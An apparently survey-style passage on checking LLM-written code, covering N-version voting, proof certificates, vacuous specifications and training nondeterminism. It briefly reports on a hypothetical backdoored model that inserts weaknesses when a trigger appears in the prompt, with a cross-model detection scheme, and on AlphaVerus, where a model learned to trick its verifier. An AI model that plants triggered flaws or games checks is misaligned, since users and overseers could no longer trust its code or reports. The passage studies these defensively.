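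A failure rate also applies only to the tasks on which it was measured. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, had 14 models write thousands of programs for three short mathematical problems. On one, known as 3n+1, five commercial models wrote 1,700 programs in C++, and all but seven passed every test. When the same models solved the same problem in Pascal, 858 of 1,700 programs failed to compile or failed every test. On another problem, which asks for the prime factors of a factorial, only 151 of their 1,700 C++ programs passed every test. A prediction based on the 0.4% failure rate for 3n+1 in C++ would have been too low by a factor of more than 200. The researchers suggest that details such as the exact output format may have caused many of the failures on the factorial problem.

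Even within one task, the choice of inputs matters. Jones (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system safety mailing list, mentions a C compiler that a language model wrote. The compiler did very well on correct C code, which makes up most of the model's training data, and very badly on incorrect code.

The count of checked programs restarts at zero when the generator changes, because a new model version, system prompt or set of agent tools may change the failure rate. Customers of a commercial service may not learn about every such change, in which case they can't tell how long their estimate remained valid.

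### Several versions of one program

A team can ask a model for the same program several times and compare the results, instead of estimating how often the model fails. Engineers proposed this for human programmers decades ago under the name N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions on each input and uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently and rarely, the majority is very unlikely to be wrong.

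In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write the Launch Interceptor Program in Pascal, without communicating. The program takes radar points and a set of parameters, evaluates 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be admitted to the experiment. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) notes that the tests were generated separately for each version, so that they would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs. Versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

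Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why this should be expected. Some inputs are harder than others, and they tend to be harder for everyone. Suppose a version fails on 1% of easy inputs and 9% of hard ones, and half of all inputs are hard.

| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | All inputs | Prediction from a uniform 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 1% | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| Two versions both fail | 0.01% | 0.81% | 0.41% | 0.25% |
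| At least two of three versions fail | 0.03% | 2.28% | 1.16% | 0.73% |

The programmers in this example do not copy from one another, and on any given input their versions fail independently. But if one version fails, there is a 90% chance that the input is a hard one, which raises the second version's chance of failing from 5% to 8.2%. In general, the probability that both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the difficulty, here 0.25% + 0.16%. This correlation makes redundancy less effective, but voting among three versions still reduces the failure rate from 5% to 1.16%.

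Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to versions from different development processes. If the inputs that are hard for one process are easy for the other, both versions fail on 1% × 9%, or 0.09%, of inputs, which is less often than if they failed independently. This is the reason for using different programming languages or different models.

### Repeating the experiment with language models

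Ron and colleagues reran the Knight and Leveson experiment with 69 machine-written programs. They gave the original specification to five coding agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 48 admitted programs, 27 never failed on the million test inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

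Most of these joint failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. The points (0, 0), (1, 0.01) and (2, 0) fit inside a circle of radius 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of about 50. Programs in all three languages and from several agent systems contained this mistake, and many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

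Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They regard this as strong evidence that the technique is useful, but the benefit is uneven. One very bad program accounts for more than half of all the failures in the pool, and the other 47 average about 173. Voting suppresses such a program well because the other two members of its group outvote it. But voting can't remove a mistake that two members share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

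In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result on a larger set of tasks. They used twelve models, five languages and 224 programming problems, leaving out those that were too easy or too hard to be informative. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and combined the rest. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. The programs also agreed more closely in their failures on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where a second program would be most useful.

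A human-written program and a generated one may complement each other better than two programs from the same source. Almeida and colleagues studied pairs of programs, counting a pair as failing only if both programs failed. For a problem called Factovisors, they looked at pools in which an average program failed on one input in 100,000. Pairs of human programs were 212 times as reliable as single programs, pairs of generated programs 119 times, and mixed pairs 407 times. In some pools for the 3n+1 problem, mixed pairs were even more reliable than they would be if the two programs failed independently. The researchers caution that at such low failure rates, a single remaining kind of fault can dominate the results. Counting only joint failures suits systems in which either program can trigger a safe shutdown. If the programs calculate a number and their answers differ, someone still has to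 decide which one to use.

### Using disagreement as a test

Comparing versions can also reveal errors before anyone puts the program to use. If an input has only one correct output and two programs give different outputs for it, at least one of the programs is wrong. A tester can detect this without knowing the correct output.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn the observation into a measurement. For a given task, they define a model's incoherence I as the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs on a random input. The error E is the probability that one generated program gives a wrong output. Two programs can differ only if the first or the second is wrong, and each of these has probability E, so

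I ≤ 2E

If pairs of programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the average error is therefore at least 5%. The 3/n calculation also applies to incoherence, so 299 random comparisons without a difference show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%. But low incoherence puts no upper limit on the error, because all the programs could give the same wrong answer.

The researchers tested 16 models on two collections of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. The programs disagreed at least once in 69% of the MBPP tasks with errors and 66% of the HumanEval tasks with errors. When all the programs agreed, the average error was still 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% over all tasks, and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 11%.

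Comparing programs is more useful when they vary. When Valentin and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 0.2 to 1, the detection rate on MBPP rose from 54% to 81%. A deterministic model would write the same program ten times, so comparing the copies would reveal nothing. A team that wants both repeatable output and this check could fix a different random seed for each program and record the seeds.

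Valentin and colleagues stress that the method never raises a false alarm, but this holds only if the task has exactly one correct output for every input. A request such as "Sort the customers by name" allows several, so two acceptable programs can disagree. The disagreement is still useful because it shows that the request is ambiguous.

The reverse can happen too, as Trail of Bits showed with a translation from C to Python. The C function takes an integer n and returns n + 1. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 all translated it into a Python function that returns n + 1. The two functions look equivalent but differ when n is the largest value its C type can hold. C leaves the result undefined when a signed integer grows too large for its type, so the C function might return a negative number, crash the program or do something else. Python integers have no such limit, so the Python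 function returns the next larger number.

The two functions return the same result on every input for which C defines one, and many reviewers would accept the translation. But it is wrong if another part of the original program relied on how the compiler handled overflow. Trail of Bits argues that translating the function exactly requires knowing what the C programmer intended. None of the three models' responses mentioned this, and comparing their programs would not have revealed it, because all three gave the same answer.

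### Comparing models to find tampering

Agreement between models might also help against a model that someone has deliberately corrupted. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (McDanel, 2025) considers an attacker who trains a model to insert a weakness only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular copyright header. The prompts for a random sample of 300 programs would be unlikely to include the trigger, so all 300 programs could be clean.

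McDanel proposes that several independently trained models each write a program for the same request, and that each program then be scored by the other models. For a program c with k tokens w_1 to w_k, the fit with model M is the average log probability that M assigns to each token, given the ones before it:

L(c, M) = (1/k) Σ log P(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1}, M)

A program's score is the average of −L over all the models except the one that wrote it. A low score means that the other models could easily have written the same text. The user picks the program with the lowest score. If one model has inserted a back door, the others should assign a low probability to its tokens.

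According to McDanel, the models must have different origins, so that they do not share the same weakness, and the malicious part must be fairly large relative to the program, because the score is an average. For example, if a typical token has a log probability of −0.3 and an attacker changes five tokens out of 1,000 to ones with a log probability of −8, the score rises only from 0.30 to about 0.34. An unusual but harmless choice of variable names might well have the same effect. McDanel reports no experiments, so it is unknown how often the method would catch a real attack. Because the score measures how ordinary the code looks, a mistake that many models make, like the one with the circles, would probably get a good score.

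### Five versions of a drawing program

Most of these studies used programs of no more than a few hundred lines. Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, applied the idea to a complete vector graphics application. Working in the evenings over seven weeks, he used Claude to build versions in Rust, Swift, OCaml and Python and a simpler one for the browser. All five read the same 23,000-line specification, which describes the panels, dialogs, tools and much of their behaviour in a form that software can interpret directly. The project has about 4,600 automated tests, but Hickey also worked through lists of manual checks in each version, including 98 checks for the colour panel. The manual checks caught differences in appearance and timing that the automated tests missed, and they took more of his remaining time than anything else.

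The most useful differences came from gaps in the specification. A user who drags a colour's saturation down to zero gets grey, whatever the hue. In the Python and Rust versions the hue then jumped to zero, so dragging the saturation back up turned a green into a red. The OCaml and Swift versions kept the old hue. The specification allowed both behaviours until Hickey changed it to require that the program keep the hue.

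In a similar case, a majority vote would have picked the wrong answer. Printers mix colours from cyan, magenta, yellow and black, and at 100% black the other three don't change what the user sees. Three of the four main versions set those colours to zero at that point, so the user's colour was lost when the black was reduced again. The fourth kept them, and Hickey decided it was right. Comparing the versions was valuable because it led him to consider the question.

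Hickey acknowledges that the versions are not independent in the classical sense, because they share a specification and the training data of the models that wrote the code. He also notes that he carried changes from one version to the next in a fixed order. He estimates that the second version exposes most gaps in a specification and that three or four versions would have given him most of the benefit.

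In a message to the mailing list about Hickey's paper, Jones concluded that when versions are inexpensive to produce, the question of correctness moves from the code to the specification. In reply, Martyn (2026) recalled Knight and Leveson's explanation of their result, that people who learned programming in similar ways make the same mistakes. He wrote that several language models may have a similar weakness, and he hoped for more research before anyone called the technique adequate for safety applications that need high dependability.

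## Checking every generated program with a proof

Sampling a model's output or voting among several programs leaves some chance that the program a team uses is wrong. A proof about that program holds no matter how often the model fails on other requests. In the 1990s, computer scientists developed two ways to use such proofs, proof-carrying code and translation validation, both for code whose producer could not be trusted in advance.

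### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, dealt with an operating system that has to run machine code from a source it does not trust. A common case is a packet filter, a small function that an application supplies to pick out the network packets it wants. The filter runs fastest inside the privileged core of the operating system, where a mistake could overwrite the system's own data. With proof-carrying code, the system can accept the filter without trusting its author:

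1. The operating system publishes a safety policy that states exactly what foreign code may do. The policy for a filter might allow it to read only the packet and to write only to a small scratch area.
2. The supplier proves that the filter's machine code obeys the policy and attaches the proof to the code.
3. The operating system works out from the code it received what has to be true for the code to be safe, and checks that the proof establishes it.
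4. If the check succeeds, the filter runs at full speed, with no safety checks along the way.

The proof is a certificate, a record that accompanies a result and lets a small program check the result without repeating the work. Finding a proof can take a lot of effort, but the supplier does that work. The operating system doesn't need a signature either. If someone changes the code in transit, the proof will usually no longer fit and the check will fail. If the proof still fits, the changed code is still safe.

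A safety policy covers little of what the code is meant to do. A packet filter that selects the wrong packets still passes the check if it accesses only the memory it is allowed to use.

### Translation validation

*Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed checking each translation a compiler makes, instead of trying to prove in advance that the compiler translates every program correctly. Every time the compiler runs, an automatic tool tries to prove that the output correctly implements the input. The tool needs a mathematical framework that can describe both.

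Suppose the source contains y = 2 * x and the compiler produces an instruction that shifts the bits of x left by one place. The tool turns both into formulas and searches for a value of x that makes their results differ. If it proves that no such value exists, this translation is correct, even if the same compiler would mistranslate the next line.

In *Translation Validation for Synchronous Languages*, Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel applied the method to a generator that turns system designs into C. They point out that a proof about the generator itself would "freeze" its design, because any change would require a new proof. A validator can keep checking the output of new versions, which suits language models because their providers replace them every few months.

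Translation validation needs a source program with a defined meaning. A prompt has no such meaning, so code from a language model has to be checked against a formal specification instead. In *P³*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) define this specification as a pair (P, Q). The precondition P defines which inputs are permitted, and the postcondition Q specifies how the output must relate to the input. The model has to deliver a program and a certificate that lets a verifier establish that, for every input satisfying P, the program finishes and returns an output satisfying Q.

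### The argument that randomness does not matter

If every program comes with such a certificate, it may seem irrelevant that the generator is random:

1. Soundness: the checker accepts a program only if the program meets its specification.
2. Specification: the specification says what the user wanted.
3. Repeatability: anyone can run the check again on the same program and get the same verdict.
4. Deployment: the program that runs is the one the checker accepted.
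5. Therefore the running program does what the user wanted, whatever process wrote it.

None of the premises is about the generator. It could be a language model sampled at a high temperature, and the temperature would affect only how long the user waits for an acceptable program. The conclusion follows even without the premise that the check is repeatable. That premise is for people who did not run the check themselves and would otherwise have to trust someone else's record of the result.

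### Soundness: checking the solver's answers

Many program verifiers leave the last step of a proof to a solver. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, translates a program and its specification into logical formulas, each describing a way the program could violate the specification, and passes them to a solver called z3. If a formula is satisfiable, some combination of values makes it true, and z3 can return those values for anyone to try. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every formula, Verus accepts the program as free of violations. However, z3 returns nothing with which to check an "unsatisfiable" result, and researchers have found dozens of bugs that made z3 return wrong results.

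Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, presents a system that accepts an "unsatisfiable" only with a certificate. His smallest example has two variables, x and y, each either true or false, and four conditions, called clauses:

- Clause 1: x or y
- Clause 2: x or not y
- Clause 3: not x or y
- Clause 4: not x or not y

Each clause rules out one of the four possible combinations of values, so no combination satisfies every clause. Listing the combinations works for two variables but not for 300, which have 2^300 combinations. The certificate therefore gives an argument in two steps, each with a hint that lists the clauses to use, in order.

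- Step 5 adds the clause "x", with the hint 1, 2. The checker supposes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. So x must be true.
- Step 6 adds the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, with the hint 5, 3, 4. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 is false.

A solver may search for hours before it finds useful clauses like the one in step 5. The checker only follows the hints, without searching, so it can be small enough for someone to prove it correct.

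Philipp built checkers for several kinds of certificate, covering arithmetic and other theories as well as true-or-false variables. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but not the code or the proofs. Most certificate formats have two checkers. One comes from Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small proof kernel checks every theorem. The other is a faster Rust program verified with Verus.

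Philipp's fast checkers are verified with Verus, which relies on z3, the solver they are supposed to check. He therefore had the checkers certify each answer z3 gave during their own verification. This would be circular if the fast checkers were the only ones, but the system accepts a certificate only if a checker that does not use Verus has accepted it too.

In the evaluation, Verus sent z3 3,726 queries about 20 Rust packages, and the system certified z3's answer to all of them. Both checkers accepted the certificates for 3,710 queries, and a separate chain of tools handled the other 16, which were about fixed-width binary numbers. The checks took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as the verification itself. Philipp says the result does not estimate coverage for arbitrary Verus code. Three of the packages were the checkers, and the other 17 were examples that he or his agents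 had written.

A certificate shows that a formula is unsatisfiable, but not that Verus generated the right formula, so the system also uses translation validation. Verus translates a program in several stages. For each query, a validator recomputes the last stage and compares its result with what Verus sent to z3. The validator relies on a formal description of one of Verus's internal languages. Four of six independent reviews of this description found errors, although the validator had reported complete success every time. In one case, two components split the same text into symbols differently, and the system certified a false claim.

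### Defects in solvers and proof checkers

While testing his checkers, Philipp found that four solvers sometimes answer "unsatisfiable" when a solution exists. One was z3 in its standard configuration. It was given three conditions on a set B of whole numbers: every element of B is 0, 1, 2 or 3, B contains 0, and the union of B with itself has four elements. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three, but z3 answered that no such set exists. Verus never sends z3 questions about finite sets, so this bug did not affect the 3,726 queries, but another user who relied on the answer would have had a proof of something false.

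A fifth solver, Sundance, produced a valid proof for the wrong problem. Its input can contain temporary assumptions that the solver should later drop, but Sundance kept them all and proved that the whole collection was contradictory. Philipp's verified checker correctly accepted the proof, because the collection Sundance described was contradictory. A checker therefore has to read the original problem instead of relying on the solver's version.

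Three existing proof checkers also accepted false proofs that solvable problems had no solution. The best known, drat-trim, read a number with a leading zero in base 8, so it took −010 to mean −8 and reported a contradiction that did not exist. A separate checker is therefore no guarantee if nobody has verified it. Philipp reported the defects to the maintainers on 18 November 2026. Within three days, the maintainers of clasp, one of the solvers, had fixed both of its defects, and the maintainers of z3 had closed three reports, two of them with a fix.

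### What Philipp's system still trusts

Philipp writes that his approach "moves trust; it does not remove it." The trusted base no longer includes the solvers or the agents, but it does include the proof kernel of Isabelle/HOL, several compilers, Verus's standard library and the early stages of its translation, the programs that read the input and print the verdict, and the specifications.

People have to review only about 5,100 lines of specifications, while the agents wrote some 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. But the results also depend on about 8,500 lines of unproved parsers, drivers and output code that no human has reviewed. Philipp relies on second implementations and on mutation testing, which introduces deliberate faults to see whether the tests catch them. The parser for binary and floating-point numbers has no second implementation, and the agents' own tests missed 15 of 18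 deliberate faults in it. Three of the 15 could have led to false results, for example by confusing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". After the agents added 101 tests, the tests caught all 18 faults.

All the agents came from one model family, so they may share blind spots, like the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Philipp argues that this matters little for the proofs, because different proof kernels and solvers check them. It matters more for the parsers, reviews and specifications, which have no such outside check.

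### Specification: proofs that establish very little

Even a sound checker can only compare a program with the specification it is given. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, examined what "verified" had meant for a system that uses a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and then translates them into Python. They rebuilt the system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on three collections of programming problems. They checked whether each accepted program had a postcondition, and whether any postcondition used a condition or function defined in a separate specification.

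| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 1,625 programs, but only about 30 of them had a postcondition tied to a specification. Without a postcondition, Dafny still proves that a program finishes and avoids certain errors, such as reading past the end of a list, but not that its answer is right. The evidence that most answers were right came from HumanEval's basic tests, which 92.6% of the generated programs passed.

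Vempaty and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that should return the largest number in a list. In one version, the specification correctly defines the condition under the name MaxCorrect, but the program has no postcondition that refers to it, so Dafny accepts the program without comparing it with the definition. In another version, the postcondition does refer to MaxCorrect, but MaxCorrect requires only that the result is not negative. The program returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7], and Dafny accepts that too. A full specification requires that the result is in the list and that no element of the list is larger. A program could meet the first requirement alone by always returning the first element, or the second alone by returning any sufficiently large number.

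The 1.9% does not measure how many specifications Claude can write, because the model was imitating an example in its prompt. The researchers copied that prompt from the original system, and its example has no postcondition and puts the expected results into tests that run later. Vempaty and colleagues blame the use of the acceptance rate as a measure of quality, not the system. Their own check is purely syntactic, so it rejects a good postcondition that the program states directly, such as "the result equals 2 * x", and accepts a named condition that is always true.

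The researchers' own system, VCG, enforces the check, so every program it counts as fully verified has postconditions tied to a specification. Some of these programs still failed tests withheld from the system. On MBPP-Rust, a set of 208 small tasks, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs failed, or 11.48%. On 687 harder problems from the VeriContest benchmark, 229 of 1,545 failed, or 14.82%. The cause may be weak specifications, the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code that connects a program to its tests, or the tests themselves. The study does not separate these causes.

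A more direct test is to turn the postcondition into a small program and run it on correct and incorrect outputs. It should accept the correct ones and reject the others. VeriContest includes this test in a set of checks that also compares preconditions. Of the 1,316 VCG programs that were fully verified and passed the hidden tests, 535 (40.7%) passed every check. Many apparently correct programs therefore had incorrect specifications.

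### Can models write the specifications?

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked six models to write specifications of the 164 HumanEval problems for the proof assistant Rocq. One problem asks for a list in which only the elements at positions divisible by three are sorted. The specification needs three conditions: the output contains the same elements as the input, the elements at the other positions are unchanged, and the elements at the chosen positions are in ascending order. If the specification omits the second condition, a program that sorts the whole list will pass.

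A specification was acceptable if it compiled and a language model could prove that it allowed every known correct output, but could not prove that it allowed any of ten incorrect outputs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the six models, wrote acceptable specifications for 28.05% of the problems.

That figure probably underestimates the model. The same prover could show that specifications handwritten by experts allowed all the correct outputs for only 30.49% of the problems. Yang and colleagues stress that a failed proof alone doesn't show whether the specification is wrong or the prover is too weak. The models also date from late 2025 or earlier. Syntax was one clear weakness, since 22% of Gemini's specifications did not compile.

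Li and colleagues use tests of this kind to check specifications for 108 real software libraries. Each specification must fit the original library's behaviour and reject deliberately changed versions. A language model then looks for specifications that are trivial or irrelevant. These checks catch many omissions, but they depend on the original library being right and on somebody having thought of the relevant changes. Even official standards contain mistakes, and Philipp found a misplaced bracket in the definition of one operation in the standard language for solvers.

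### Letting the user confirm the specification

Someone who can't program can hardly review a specification in Rocq. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal language that reads almost like English, so that users can confirm that a specification matches what they meant. The system, Astrogator, works with Ansible, a language for configuring computers. Its verifier runs each program symbolically, with placeholders instead of particular values, and checks that the program makes all the changes the specification requires.

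The researchers think of the user's intention as a set U of acceptable programs, which only the user knows. A specification s describes the set of programs that satisfy it. If s leaves out a requirement, its set includes programs outside U, and these pass the check even though the user would not want them.

Councilman and colleagues had each of six models write ten programs for each of 21 tasks, 1,260 in all, and wrote the specifications themselves. They ran nearly all the programs on virtual machines to see which worked, and 334 did. The verifier accepted 277 of these and 70 of the 926 faulty ones, so 79.8% of the accepted programs were correct, compared with 26.5% of all the programs.

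Most of the 70 faulty programs met the specification but did not do what was intended. For 61 of them, the program would have worked under an extra assumption that was false on the test machines. Astrogator can list such assumptions so that the user can reject them, but the evaluation accepted every program regardless of its assumptions. Another seven did the task but also did something unwanted. One task was to create a file only if it did not already exist, and some programs overwrote the existing file. The specification covered the case where the file was missing but did not require the program to leave an existing file unchanged.

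The verifier also rejected 57 programs that worked, often because the specification was too narrow. One task was to set the variable LC_ALL to C. The specification required the line LC_ALL=C, so the verifier rejected LC_ALL="C", which has the same effect. Rejections like these waste time but do not let a faulty program through.

### Repeatability: proofs that stop passing

A program that passed verification yesterday can fail today, even if nobody has changed what it does, because the result depends on the solver's search. A specification often contains general statements, such as "for every position in the list, …", and the solver has to choose which positions to try. It may reach a contradiction in a few steps if it chooses well, but otherwise it keeps producing new formulas until it runs out of time.

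The solver's choices depend on details that don't affect the logic. Renaming a variable or moving a function can change the order in which the solver tries its options, and a new random seed can change how it chooses among equally promising ones. Philipp cites *Mariposa*, a 2023 study by Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, for the finding that logically irrelevant changes to a query can change the solver's response. If the time limit is in seconds, the result also depends on how busy the machine is, as with the error-finding tool in Mahmud and colleagues' study.

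If the solver is sound, this instability can make it fail to confirm a true claim but can't make it accept a false one. An outsider who repeats the check may therefore be unable to confirm a correct result.

When a certificate is stored, the check can be repeated without searching for the proof again. Philipp notes that nobody can reproduce the process by which his agents wrote their code, but that anyone can re-check the finished artifacts deterministically on one laptop. This is enough to support the argument as long as the program is unchanged.

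After an edit, the verifier produces new formulas, and the solver may have to search for a new certificate. A newly generated program can require a completely different proof, even if it does the same thing. Li and colleagues give two correct programs for finding the largest number in a list. One compares the first element with the maximum of the rest, and its proof follows the same pattern as the program. The other goes through the list and keeps the largest number seen so far. Its proof needs an additional statement, not found in the specification, about what happens when this process starts from any number.

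The P³ system has the model plan the program and the proof together. Across four models and three collections of tasks, its success rate was 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points higher than that of the better of two simpler methods. When the task was to delete an element from a kind of search tree, one attempt to write the program first and prove it afterwards failed after 6,344 lines, while the planned version succeeded in 1,105.

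### Deployment: from the checked text to the running program

In proof-carrying code, the proofs cover the machine code that the processor runs. Most current verifiers instead check source code that other software still has to translate. Dafny compiles its programs to Python or Rust, for example, and the Rust compiler then produces a binary. In Vempaty and colleagues' study, 209 of the 9,731 programs that Dafny had accepted on LiveCodeBench v6 could not be compiled to Python. Those failures were obvious, but a mistranslation that produced no error would not be.

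The translation into formulas can also be wrong. Philipp knows of three bugs in the early stages of the Verus version he used. Each lets an ordinary Rust package pass verification with a false claim. The solver correctly finds the formula unsatisfiable, and the certificate is valid, but the formula does not accurately describe the program. His own checkers do not use the features involved.

A verifier can also miss a fault in the last few lines of a program if the specification doesn't cover them. In one of Philipp's tests, a deliberate fault swapped the two endings of a checker, so that it printed "verified" for every proof it had rejected. Verus accepted this version because the specification did not yet cover the printed verdict. After Philipp extended the specification to cover the choice of ending, Verus caught the fault.

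The proof checker cake_lpr was built with a verified compiler, so its guarantee extends to its machine code. Philipp's checker depends on the ordinary Rust compiler but was about eight times as fast. Users therefore have to choose between speed and a smaller trusted base.

Reproducible builds help with a different problem, a binary that does not come from the verified source. In Philipp's process, a separate agent rebuilds the software from a clean state and compares the binaries bit for bit. His system also lists everything a user still has to trust for each artifact. Nobody outside the system yet signs these lists or ties them to the hash of a particular binary, so a user who receives a list and a binary can't be sure they belong together.

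The environment can also differ from what the verifier assumed. Five of the programs that Astrogator accepted were supposed to create a directory, but they set its owner to a user who did not exist on the test machines. They would have worked on a machine where that user existed.

### Retrying until the check passes

A team with an automatic checker will usually let the model try again until a draft passes. Suppose that 10% of drafts are correct and all of these pass, but 2% of the wrong drafts also pass because of a gap in the specification. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 correct ones and 18 of the 900 wrong ones pass, so about 15% of the accepted programs are wrong. If the task is harder and only 1% of drafts are correct, the same checker passes 10 correct drafts and about 20 wrong ones, so about 66% of the accepted programs are wrong.

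In general, let c be the share of drafts that are correct, s the share of correct drafts that pass and f the share of wrong drafts that pass. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is

W = (1 − c) f / (c s + (1 − c) f)

The table gives W for several values, with s = 1.

| Correct drafts | 2% of wrong drafts pass | 0.2% pass | 0.02% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 15% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
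| 1% | 66% | 17% | 1.9% |

If no wrong draft can pass, W is zero however bad the generator is, and the four-premise argument holds exactly. If the check has even a small gap, W depends on the generator's quality again. When only 1% of drafts are correct, keeping W below 1% requires a check that passes at most about one in 10,000 wrong drafts. Teams are most likely to rely on retries for tasks the model often gets wrong, where a gap does the most damage.

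For Astrogator, c is 26.5%, s is 82.9% and f is 7.6%, which gives the 20% of accepted programs that were wrong. This share varied widely between tasks. In one task, the program had to copy a file from one place to another on the remote machine. All 60 drafts were wrong, mostly because they took the file from the wrong computer, and the verifier accepted 49 of them. Anyone who had retried until a draft passed would have received a wrong program every time, usually at the first attempt. Without this task, only 7% of the accepted programs were wrong. The models also produced no correct draft for three other tasks, but the verifier rejected all 180 drafts. Retrying on those tasks would have produced no accepted program, which is better than a wrong program with a proof.

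If the drafts are independent, the number of attempts on a given task doesn't change the chance that the accepted program is wrong. But needing many attempts suggests that the task is hard. In the example, the model needs about 8 drafts on average when 10% are correct, and about 34 when 1% are. Limiting the number of drafts therefore filters out more of the harder tasks. Suppose a team has equal numbers of both kinds. If it keeps going until a draft passes, 41% of its accepted programs are wrong. If it gives up after five drafts, it gets a program for 47% of the easier tasks and 14% of the harder ones, and 27% of the accepted programs are wrong.

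The formula treats f as fixed, but a model can get better at passing the verifier without getting better at the task if it sees the verifier's error messages or its developers train it on the verifier's results. Philipp describes two earlier systems that generate proofs for Verus. In AlphaVerus, the model learned to trick the verifier when no filter prevented it, and in AutoVerus, a filter rejected 12% of the candidate proofs as unsafe.

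## Why the same training recipe produces different models

A proof can show whether a generated program meets its specification, but nobody has a specification for everything a model's weights should do. An outsider can still try to check where the weights came from by repeating the training run, but the repeat usually produces different weights, even when the developers described the run honestly.

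A training run consists of many thousands of similar steps. In each one, the software takes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the examples. It then computes the gradient, which indicates how the loss would change if each weight changed, and adjusts all the weights slightly. In the simplest version,

w_(t+1) = w_t − η g_t

where w_t stands for the weights at step t, g_t for the gradient and η for the learning rate. The gradient is a sum over every token in the batch, and each term depends on the long sums inside the model's matrix multiplications. Different starting weights, different batches or a different order of addition can therefore all lead to different weights.

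### Where the differences enter

Some of the differences are intentional. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Because these choices come from pseudo-random generators, a developer who records the seeds can in principle repeat them. Hatta adds that in a distributed run, the numbers drawn also depend on how the software schedules its workers. The effect of a seed also depends on the data-processing code. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) retrained the Pythia models, a family of small open language models, with new seeds. The training software shuffles documents before it packs them into sequences, so a new seed changes what each sequence contains as well as when it appears in training.

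Even with fixed seeds, arithmetic on a single GPU can vary between runs. The kernels that generate text normally add in a repeatable order, but training also needs a backward pass, which computes the gradient layer by layer from the output back to the input. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, note that attention kernels often use atomic additions in this pass. These add to a shared total in whatever order the GPU's cores finish. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, studied run-to-run variation in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations. In one test, it changed an operation's output by only 0.003%. No seed controls this variation, so users could only switch it off, which reduced speed by about 15%.

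Software also chooses automatically among several kernels for the same operation. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library for matrix multiplication, picks a kernel from the size of the matrices using an unpublished rule. An autotuner instead times the candidates, so a small change in timing can lead it to pick a kernel that adds in a different order. How early a kernel fetches its next numbers affects only its speed, but the number of threads that share a sum affects how the numbers are grouped, which can change the result. A new GPU driver can also change the bits of the result, because the driver sometimes produces the final machine code when the program starts.

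Large models need many GPUs, and most ways of dividing the work also divide the sums. Data parallelism gives each GPU part of the batch, so the gradient becomes a sum of partial sums. Tensor parallelism divides individual matrix multiplications. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is harmless if each GPU computes some of the outputs completely. But language models alternate layers divided this way with layers in which each GPU holds only part of every sum, and the GPUs have to add their parts together. Pipeline parallelism, which places whole layers on different GPUs, does not divide any sums.

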